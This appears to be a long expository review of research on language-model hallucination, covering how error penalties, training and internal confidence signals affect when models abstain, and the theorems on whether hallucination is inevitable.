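Software outside the model can make the comparison instead. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it in a fresh chat whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon corrected each probability by converting it into a success rate observed on answers already marked right or wrong. The software released an answer only if the corrected probability was above t.

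Coverage now fell as the threshold rose, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold. The clearest benefit came at t = 0.5, where 71% of the released answers were right and all 12 models scored higher. At 0.75, Moon couldn't detect a difference in score between the two methods.

The correction relied on marked answers from the same set of questions, but a developer won't have marked answers to the questions users ask next. It failed when Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At t = 0.75 the software released 29% of the answers, and the published scores imply that only about 52% of those were right, so always abstaining would have scored higher. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious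 but did no harm. With an external threshold, coverage can't rise as t rises, but accuracy on new kinds of question isn't guaranteed.

### The leading models that did respond

The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested with open rubrics abstained more as the threshold rose. The scores that Moon reproduces can be used to estimate how much this reduced errors. At L = 9, where each error loses nine points, GPT-5 averaged −1.34 points per question. It got 50% of questions right when told to guess, so it probably got between 0 and 50% right at L = 9. That would mean it got between 15% and 20% wrong, compared with 44% when the prompt stated no rule.

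So GPT-5 more than halved its errors. Some of that drop came from stating any rule at all, since by the same reasoning its errors had already fallen to 32% or less at L = 1. At L = 9, at least 29% of the answers it gave were still wrong, far above the 10% limit.

Size may be part of the reason these models responded when so many others didn't. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model made better use of a supplied probability. But size alone can't explain it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 235-billion-weight Qwen 3 were among the models that barely reacted in the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues. Release date explains even less. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the most responsive model on GPQA, while Gemini 3 Flash, from the same generation as Gemini 3 Pro, hardly changed its abstention rate in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

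The wording of the rule also differed. Kalai and colleagues state the threshold, while Mohamadi and colleagues give the points and leave the model to work out the threshold. Moon's small models were given an explicit threshold and still didn't follow it, so a model may need both a clear threshold and enough ability to apply it. The type of question could also matter, because a model often can't recall the obscure facts that Kalai and colleagues asked for, but nearly always has an answer after working through a mathematics problem. None of these studies varied the model, the wording and the type of question separately, so they don't establish why the results differed.

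They also don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to be the newest model in any of them, and Kim and Jung tested it at only one penalty. It picked an invalid option on 19% of the questions it had reliably solved, about twice GPT-5's rate.

### Training a model to read the penalty

If prompting alone doesn't work, a developer can train the model on prompts that state different penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, drawing the penalty for each problem at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stating it in the prompt. After training, the model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points over the whole range. When they trained a separate model for each fixed penalty, the models' abstention rates differed by 34 percentage points.

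The model may ignore the stated penalty because it can still earn a respectable reward with one compromise policy. Its expected reward is then its share of right answers minus 3.6 times its share of wrong ones, because 3.6 is the average penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 scored slightly higher than the one trained on varying penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues report that BCRL, another method that puts the threshold in the prompt during training, also produced a model that didn't adapt to the threshold.

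Moon tried training OLMo 3 7B on examples instead of rewards. Each example paired a trivia question with the model's own answer if the corrected probability was above the stated threshold, and with "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows how many of 1,000 test questions each version answered and how many answers the external threshold would have released.

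| Coverage at threshold t | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| External threshold | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, the reverse of what the rule requires. The version trained on four answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it abstained at a lower threshold but answered at a higher one on only 0.1% of the questions. It also beat constant abstention at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training, but not at 0.75. Moon trained this version only once and on 50% more examples, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone. Results also depend on the model, since Qwen2.5-7B beat constant abstention at 0.75 after training on only two thresholds.

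However, a simple request for short answers removed nearly all of the caution that training had added. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions of OLMo 3 answered about 93% of the questions at t = 0.75, where they had previously answered 5% or fewer.

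## Can a language model tell when it does not know?

A penalty for errors can help a model choose which questions to answer only if something inside the model differs between the questions it would get right and those it would get wrong. Without such a signal, a stricter penalty would make the model withhold answers at random, losing right and wrong ones in equal proportion. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that current language models have no such signal, so better incentives can't cure hallucination.

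### The argument that incentives can't work

Ackermann and Emanuilov base their argument on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents words by their relations to other words. It places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together because they often occur together in texts, not because it represents two people and a city. From this they infer that a transformer has nothing to check the truth of a statement against.

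They add that a transformer must always continue the text, so they think it is a mistake to describe a model as choosing to guess rather than abstain.

The most important premise for incentives is that a model has no internal sign that it lacks knowledge. Where the training data are thin, the model finds only weak associations and fills the gap with something plausible, such as a biography of a scholar who never existed. Ackermann and Emanuilov hold that it can't distinguish a weak association from a missing fact. If so, a reward for abstaining might change how often the model writes "I don't know", but couldn't make that answer depend on whether it knows.

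A model must always produce text, but that text can be "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write this, but object that it would only be repeating a pattern in contexts that resemble its training examples. The prompting experiments partly support this objection, because a single line offering the reply "I abstain" changed small models' behavior far more than the stated penalty did. But a learned pattern can depend on the model's internal state as well as on the wording of the question.

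To follow an error penalty, a model needs only some internal quantity that tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. It doesn't need a concept of truth, just as a barometer needs no concept of rain to be useful, because its reading tends to fall before rain. The strength of a model's associations may be one such quantity. If models hallucinate where associations are weak, as Ackermann and Emanuilov themselves argue, then weak associations are a warning sign, though an imperfect one, because many true facts are also rare in texts.

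An example from Ackermann and Emanuilov's earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), is also evidence against their position. A model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle may write a fluent essay, although Aristotle lived many centuries earlier. The same model often gives the right dates when asked directly when the two men lived, so it has the information to reject the question but doesn't use it. The paper also lists training that rewards complete answers and penalizes refusals as one cause of hallucination, which is close to the view they later reject.

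### The Licensing Oracle

Their experimental evidence comes from a system they built and describe in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025). The Oracle is a program that checks a model's draft reply before the user sees it. It breaks the reply into simple claims, such as "Colorado River, length, 2,334 km", and looks each one up in a database. It also applies rules, for example that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If a claim is missing from the database or breaks a rule, the user gets "I don't know" instead of the draft.

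The main database holds 118,047 facts about US rivers, mostly from DBpedia, a collection of structured data extracted from Wikipedia. With the Oracle, the system correctly answered 89.1% of the river questions and 89.0% of 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which. It gave no false answers to questions that the database couldn't settle, and its "abstention precision" was 1.0.

Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the database doesn't support the model's claim. The Oracle abstains mainly for that same reason, so the definition almost guarantees a score at or near 1.0. If the model gives the wrong length for a river whose true length is in the database, the Oracle replies "I don't know", and this counts as appropriate even though the system had the answer. But *Incentives or Ontology?*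 says the score means that every answer the Oracle let through was correct.

"Correct" here means the answer agrees with the database. A language model filled in about 15% of the river attributes, so the Oracle could approve a claim one model made up because another model had made up the same claim earlier. The evaluation also assumed that the program extracts claims from the reply without mistakes. The Oracle contributed little to the high accuracy. Without any filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 50.1% of the river questions right from memory and 89.5% when it received relevant passages.

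Even a perfect filter wouldn't show that incentives fail, because the model might still learn to make fewer errors itself. To show that they fail, Ackermann and Emanuilov would have had to train a model with an error penalty and find that it still couldn't choose which questions to decline. Instead, they fine-tuned a four-billion-weight model, Gemma 3, without a penalty, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers. Afterward, 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. They call this barely better than chance, which they put at 50%. But if the model abstained at random, the share of appropriate abstentions would match the share of questions that warranted one, which needn't be half. The training also seems to have damaged the model, whose accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.6%. According to the paper, picking one of the five options at random would give 20%.

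The TruthRL penalty experiments are a better test. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory, training it with the three-way reward instead of the binary one removed ten wrong answers for each right answer lost. Withholding answers at random would have removed only about 1.3, so the model must have been using some sign of which answers were likely to be wrong.

### Looking for the signal before the first word

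In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sign inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They mixed answerable questions with unanswerable ones, which either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. Just before writing its first word, a model scores every word it could write. The researchers took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among words that begin a reply such as "I don't know". Whether this margin was positive or negative correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

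For a randomly chosen pair of answerable and unanswerable questions, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. This is an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across models and datasets, so every model had some internal sign that a question was unanswerable. But the models were still about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions.

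To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues examined the models' parts. A transformer has many layers, each with several attention heads, which bring in information from other words, and a network that processes the result. The researchers gave every part a dial that could turn its output down. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two separate ways, one with added pressure to open every dial and the other with added pressure to close every dial. They classed a part as promoting abstention if its dial stayed closed despite the pressure to open, and as promoting an answer if its dial stayed open despite the pressure to close.

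In the median model, only 5.2% of the parts promoted either an answer or abstention. Those that promote an answer are mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention are mainly in the last fifth of the model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the push towards abstention comes late and is too weak to overturn the earlier push to answer.

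Their interventions support part of this account. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable test questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable ones on which they abstained from 32% to 42%. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, and the models got no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the answer-promoting parts unexpectedly flipped many more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), so "answer-promoting" is too simple a label for what these parts do.

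The models also contained useful information that they weren't using. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using only the outputs of the parts they had identified. It made the right choice on 81.4% of the questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own margin, and reduced wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two datasets not used in its training, it was still better by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

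This evidence all concerns questions that nobody could answer from the material given. The study didn't test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a stranger's birthday, and a model may detect a gap in a passage more easily than a gap in its memory. Research on how models recognise entities, including Anthropic's 2025 work on features for known and unknown entities, is more relevant to gaps in memory. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that traced hallucinations to misfires in the circuits that recognise entities. A model might, for instance, recognise a scholar's name and so answer a question about the scholar's papers without having learned any of their titles.

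### Does confidence drive abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested memory directly. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to four models. The models first had to choose an answer, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its choice. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

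The earlier probability predicted which questions a model would decline. For GPT-4o, its effect was about ten times that of the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But confidence was far from the whole explanation, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

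To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers recorded the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where it preferred one only slightly. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. They then added the average difference in activity between the groups to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these questions. The rate rose to 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

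This is strong evidence that something inside Gemma controls abstention and can be adjusted, but weaker evidence that it is an estimate of how likely Gemma is to be right. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability Gemma gave to abstaining, so the difference between them may include a mere tendency to pick the fifth option. Accuracy on answered questions also fell only from 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of the questions to 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them. These figures imply that about half of the answers it withheld at the low-confidence setting would have been right.

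The other models' abstentions were also only moderately selective. The table gives each model's accuracy when it had to answer, then its coverage and accuracy when it could abstain, worked out from the counts. The last two columns show how well two measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones: the probability the model gave to its answer and the confidence it stated when asked.

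| Model | Accuracy, forced to answer | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 43% | 69% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 56% | 71% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 18% | 77% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 73% | 57% | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at picking out errors. It still helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, so the models seem to base that decision partly on a poor indicator of error. Answer probabilities did better on another set of SimpleQA questions, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.90, so these figures vary a good deal even within one benchmark.

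Unlike most of the models in the prompting experiments, these models also responded to a stated threshold, but not accurately. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and picked the most effective one. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when allowed to do so.

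### Overconfidence and weak ranking

The four models' answer probabilities initially differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 24 to 39 percentage points. Rescaling the probabilities, using 1,000 questions with known answers, reduced the gap to between 3 and 11 points. This corrects much of the overconfidence but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong, because a wrong answer that had a higher probability than a right one before rescaling still does afterwards.

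Incentives can also make overconfidence worse. Moon compared released versions of four small open models from successive training stages on multiple-choice questions. After training on preferences between replies, the gap between the models' confidence in their chosen option and their accuracy was 9.3 percentage points wider than at the previous stage. This was not a controlled experiment, but the result fits the worry that such training favors replies that sound sure.

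The timing of a model's self-assessment also seems to matter. Moon ranked questions by the probability a model gave that its finished answer was correct, then declined the lowest-ranked ones, matching the number the model had declined. This threw away fewer correct answers than the model's own choices did. Asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer did not bring this improvement, although that result changed when Moon used a different grading program.

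Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that Gemma's internal activity reveals more about whether an answer is right than its stated confidence or answer probabilities do. They trained a simple classifier on the activity just before the answer, and it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of the answer probability.

### Detectors that pick up the wrong cue

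Other researchers report better results from detectors that use a model's internal activity, but a detector can score well without detecting hallucination. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined several such detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of replies in which models used supplied material to answer questions, write summaries or turn structured data into prose. Human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text replies, 52% of its question-answering replies and 46% of its summaries.

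Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text reply as a hallucination and passes everything else, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector, had 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version, and two others had about 0.70 and 0.71. Within a single task, where the rule is useless, ReDeEP fell to 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, which is worse than guessing. The data-to-text prompts are in a distinctive computer format, which a simple classifier could recognise perfectly from Llama's internal activity.

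The detectors failed almost completely on new material. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.80 on RAGTruth, but it scored 0.51 and ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that merely negating the test sentences reduced another detector's accuracy to chance.

The small network built by Nguyen and colleagues kept some of its advantage on new datasets, so not every internal signal is this fragile. However, it had the different task of recognising unanswerable questions before the model replied. Such questions may share a recognisable style, and Nguyen and colleagues call for further tests to rule out superficial cues in the wording.

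### How much an incentive can draw on

Models do have an internal sign of ignorance, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov claim, but it is often weak. For a rough calculation, suppose that GPT-4o's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, far enough apart to give its AUROC of 0.75. If it still answered 43% of the questions, but chose those on which it was most confident, about 82% of its answers would be right instead of 69%. A better incentive could therefore remove many of its errors without giving it any new knowledge.

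On the same assumptions, GPT-4o could answer about 15% of the questions if 90% of its answers had to be right. If its AUROC were 0.90, it could answer about 56% at that accuracy. Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.63, couldn't reach 90% accuracy at any useful coverage.

Reasoning might also strengthen the signal. Kumaran and colleagues had most of their models answer immediately, but a model that reasons first can detect inconsistencies between its steps or between two attempts. The leading models of late 2026 may also have better signals, since Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. None of these experiments tested those models.

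## Which errors remain whatever the incentives?

A clearer internal signal of ignorance would let a model withhold more of its wrong answers. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the right answer can avoid false answers, even under the mathematical theorems that researchers and journalists often cite as proof that language models can never stop hallucinating. Each theorem depends on assumptions about what the model learns from or which replies it may give. The theorems do limit how many questions a model that abstains this way can answer, and no penalty or reward for abstaining can supply facts the model never learned.

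### Why writing valid answers is harder than recognising them

Kalai and colleagues relate the errors of a newly pretrained model to its performance on an easier task, judging whether a given reply is valid. Half of the replies in this task are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible errors. To use a language model as the judge, they count a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the source of the training text contains no errors, every model satisfies

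error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model outputs an error, the misclassification rate is the share of replies it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid replies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes replies to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E| and how often those replies occur in the source text.

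Suppose every possible text states a birthday for one of 1,000 people. Of these texts, 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. The source mentions everyone equally often, but the model's training data covers only 800 of them. A calibrated model writes about those 800 people 80% of the time and gets their birthdays right. The rest of the time it writes about one of the other 200, picks a date at random, and is wrong in 364 cases out of 365, so its overall error rate is 19.9%.

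The same model can also be used as a judge. It gives every statement about the 200 unfamiliar people a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so it rejects them all. It wrongly rejects the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. Twice 10%, minus 1,000/364,000, gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%, very close to the actual figure.

The factor of two arises because valid text makes up half of the test but all of the source the model imitates. The true statements that the model misclassifies as false make up 10% of the test and therefore 20% of the source. A calibrated model must assign that 20% of its probability to low-probability statements, almost all of which are false. The model can also misclassify a false statement as true because it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|. Each such statement adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate and at least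 twice that to the error rate.

"Calibrated" here means that the model writes things about as often as they occur in the source text. It doesn't describe the model's confidence in its answers. A model that wrote only the 800 birthdays it knew would have no false confidence, but it would be badly miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, with δ = 0.2, and the lower bound on its error rate would disappear.

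Pretraining pushes the gap δ towards zero. If the model gave its high-probability replies too much or too little weight overall, rescaling them would lower the pretraining loss, so training has not finished until the gap is small. Later training has no such effect. Charts reproduced by OpenAI show that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but much less closely afterwards. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Error penalties are applied after pretraining, when a model no longer has to imitate the frequencies in its training text.

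A poor model design can also cause misclassification. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model can't finish both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" correctly, because the last two words are the same. If the two sentences are equally common and the model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, whether or not it is calibrated. No penalty can reduce these errors if the model has to answer, but a better model can. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably.

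### Facts that appear only once

The birthday example assumed that the model had no information about 200 of the 1,000 people. In practice nobody knows how much of the source text a training set has missed, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives an estimate. If one example is removed from the training data at random and treated as new, the remaining data will contain the same fact unless it appeared only once. So the chance that the next example states an unfamiliar fact is about equal to the share of training examples that state a fact that appears only once.

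Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly that rate. Their models wrote text without a prompt and had no way to abstain. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know". In their version, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so no pattern can help the model. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from N examples produces a model with

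error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

For birthdays, |E| is 364, so the second term is 0.005. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20. With a million examples, the third term is 0.118, and the minimum error rate is about 0.08 before subtracting δ. With a hundred million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the minimum rises to about 0.18. With 100,000 examples, the third term is larger than the singleton rate, so the bound gives no information.

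The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 80 of 100 training examples give Einstein's birthday and each of the other 20 gives a different stranger's, 20 of the 21 facts appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The error rate uses the same weighting, so it describes a case where people ask about Einstein four times as often as about all the strangers together.

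The bound is nearly exact. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most 0.201 with the same singleton rate and a hundred million examples. It memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it says "I don't know" as often as the source text does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. The algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. A calibrated model copies how often other people abstain, even when it hasn't learned the answer itself.

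The singleton bound doesn't explain all of the best-known hallucinations. According to Kalai and Vempala, most publications appear many times in training data, on authors' own pages and in other papers' references, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. They also see no such reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or for summaries that contradict the document, because a program could compare the two and discard the mistakes. Models still make all of these errors, though the bound doesn't prevent developers from removing them. In one case, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that a model had made up.

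Kalai and Vempala also caution that their theorem does not show hallucination is inevitable. A model that said "I don't know" to every question missing from its training data would not be calibrated, but it would make no errors of this kind. With a singleton rate of 0.20, it would leave roughly one question in five unanswered. An error penalty rewards this behavior, provided the model can tell which questions are unfamiliar.

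### A truth designed to contradict every model

A different group of theorems comes from the theory of what computers can calculate. They apply to any computer program, however well it is trained. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the diagonal argument, with which Georg Cantor proved that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one column and all possible questions along the top, and fill in each model's answers. Then define the "truth" so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. In this small example, the truth is always one more than the answer in bold:

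| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 2 | **3** |
| Truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Every model is now wrong at least once, even if the list of models is infinite. We can make each one wrong infinitely often by defining the truth for question n to differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model C, the third on the list, is then wrong on question 3 and every later question. The list can include every model that works within a reasonable time limit, at every stage of its training, and a computer could still calculate the "truth" that makes them all wrong.

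This proves that no model is right in every imaginable world, which is a much weaker result than it sounds. The argument defines the truth as whatever the models didn't say, and nobody needs a chatbot to reproduce that. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, and they list some more natural tasks that existing models fail at. One is to write out every string of a given length using two characters. There are 1,024 such strings of length 10 but more than a quadrillion of length 50, so no model could finish the longer list, though it could truthfully reply that the list is too long.

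Their formal definition counts any reply other than the single correct output as a hallucination, which would normally include "I don't know", but their discussion makes an exception for a model that never answers. Abstaining on most questions doesn't exempt a model from the theorem. If it answers even one question from outside its training data, someone can define a truth that makes the answer false. They note that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model can consult a database or other outside source of facts.

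Some real-world questions have answers that no program can always find. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can get this right in every case. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a finite number, the model combined with a list of corrections would solve the halting problem.

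The proof depends on the model having to answer. A cautious system could run the program in question for an hour, reply "it finishes" if it does, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would settle many practical cases without ever giving a false answer. Banerjee and colleagues also rely on the halting problem in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024), where they argue that better designs, data and fact-checking can't eliminate hallucination. According to Karpowicz, they reduce a model's detection of its own hallucinations to the halting problem. That excludes a checker that always reaches the right verdict, but not one that approves only what it can confirm.

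### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Even a model that answers every question could be wrong on infinitely many of them and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, in an infinite list of all possible questions, people might ask the first half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets only the first 20 right would fail on infinitely many questions, but people would ask one of those only about one time in a million.

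Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough error-free training data can, in principle, make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question in its training data with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Because very long questions are rare, the program eventually memorises nearly everything people ask as its training data grows.

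This takes an impractically large amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that any method that needs much less data must make assumptions about language, and they don't propose the memoriser for actual use. They want to show that when hallucinations are common enough to matter, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument. I think they succeed, though their theorem gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any real model.

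Suzuki and colleagues count the memoriser's blanks as hallucinations, except where a blank happens to be an acceptable reply. If hallucination means only a confident falsehood, the memoriser never hallucinates, because the only answers it can give are correct ones it has stored. Extra data lets it answer more questions, but it produces no confident falsehoods with or without that data.

All of this assumes that the future resembles the training data. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects that assumption because no finite past can guarantee correct answers in an open-ended future. If a country changes its prime minister after training, the memoriser will keep giving the old name, with no cue to abstain. False statements in the training data can likewise lead it to repeat wrong answers, but the theorems of Kalai and colleagues and of Suzuki and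 colleagues assume error-free text. In either case, a penalty can help only if the grader knows the right answer and marks the model down for the wrong one. OpenAI notes that post-training has reduced some such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Learning from true statements alone

A grader who marks answers wrong also supplies information that ordinary training text lacks. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows how much this can matter. In its main example, statements are points on a line from 0 to 1, and a learner must choose between two models. One generates random points from the left half of the line, and the other from the right half. Every point in one half is true, while the other half contains many scattered true points and is otherwise false. The training data consists of true points, with equal numbers from each half on average.

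The learner sees a similar spread of points on both sides and can't tell which side is entirely true. If it chooses the wrong model, nearly everything that model writes will be false, because a random point almost never lands on one of the scattered truths. Wu and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing and any number of examples, there is a world in which the learner chooses wrongly more than a third of the time, even though one of the two models would have been almost free of errors.

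A single point marked "false" would show the learner which side is scattered, since only that side can produce one. A reward based on checked answers supplies such a point whenever the model guesses wrong. In this example, the learner benefits from finding out that a particular statement is false, and the size of the penalty is irrelevant.

Abstention would also solve the problem, but neither of the two models can abstain. The impossibility applies to learners that must choose from a fixed set of models. A learner without that restriction can copy the training data and never hallucinate, but then it never writes anything new. Wu and colleagues show that it can do better if it knows that the truth belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of statements for which the class allows every combination of true and false. Rules such as those of arithmetic keep this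 number small. For strangers' birthdays, it grows with the number of people, so the learner needs correspondingly more data.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about programs that detect hallucinations. They prove that detection is equivalent to a problem Mark Gold studied in 1967, in which a learner sees more and more sentences from an unknown language and must eventually identify it. Identification is impossible for most collections of languages if the learner sees only correct examples.

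Suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit. A detector that has seen every number up to 100 can't tell whether 101 is an error, because the limit could be 100 or there could be no limit. However many more correct numbers it sees, it will have the same problem with the next one. But if an expert marks one number as an error, the detector knows that there is a limit, and more marked examples will reveal where it is. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with expert-labelled examples of both correct statements and errors, detection becomes possible for every collection of languages that can be written out as a list, even an infinite one.

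This result concerns whether a detector is eventually right, and it gives no error rate for one trained on a realistic amount of data. It still suggests that developers should pay people to label false statements, as well as collecting more true ones.

### Avoiding falsehoods or covering everything

Despite Gold's result, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a model that sees only correct examples of a language can eventually produce new ones that are all correct, without ever identifying the language.

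It can do this by writing only statements that are correct in every case consistent with the examples it has seen. Suppose the correct statements are the multiples of some unknown number, and the model has seen 12, 24 and 60. It can safely write 36 or 48, because any number that divides 12, 24 and 60 also divides every multiple of 12. But if the unknown number is 4, the model will miss 8, 16 and 20. If it includes them and the unknown number is 12, it will write falsehoods.

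In this toy example, more data would soon reveal the unknown number. For many richer collections of languages, the conflict remains however much data the model sees. OpenAI summarises results by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) as showing that any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Abstaining is one way to fall short of the full range. Penalising errors can lead a model to produce less invalid output, and rewarding coverage can lead it to produce more of the valid range, but neither removes the conflict.

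Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that a model will almost certainly produce falsehoods sometimes if it innovates, meaning that it gives any probability at all to statements missing from its training data. They assume that there are at most K true statements, that K is a tiny fraction of the number of unseen statements, |U|, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Any particular unseen statement is then true with a probability of at most K/|U|, so a model that innovates has a chance of at least 1 − K/|U| of sometimes producing a falsehood.

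With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, that chance is at least 99.9%. Das and Srivastava also show that, in the same example, there is at least a 95% chance that 98% or more of the model's new statements, weighted by how often it writes them, are false. Unlike the results for pretrained models, this holds whether or not the model is calibrated. A larger training set doesn't help as long as the model keeps writing new statements at the same rate.

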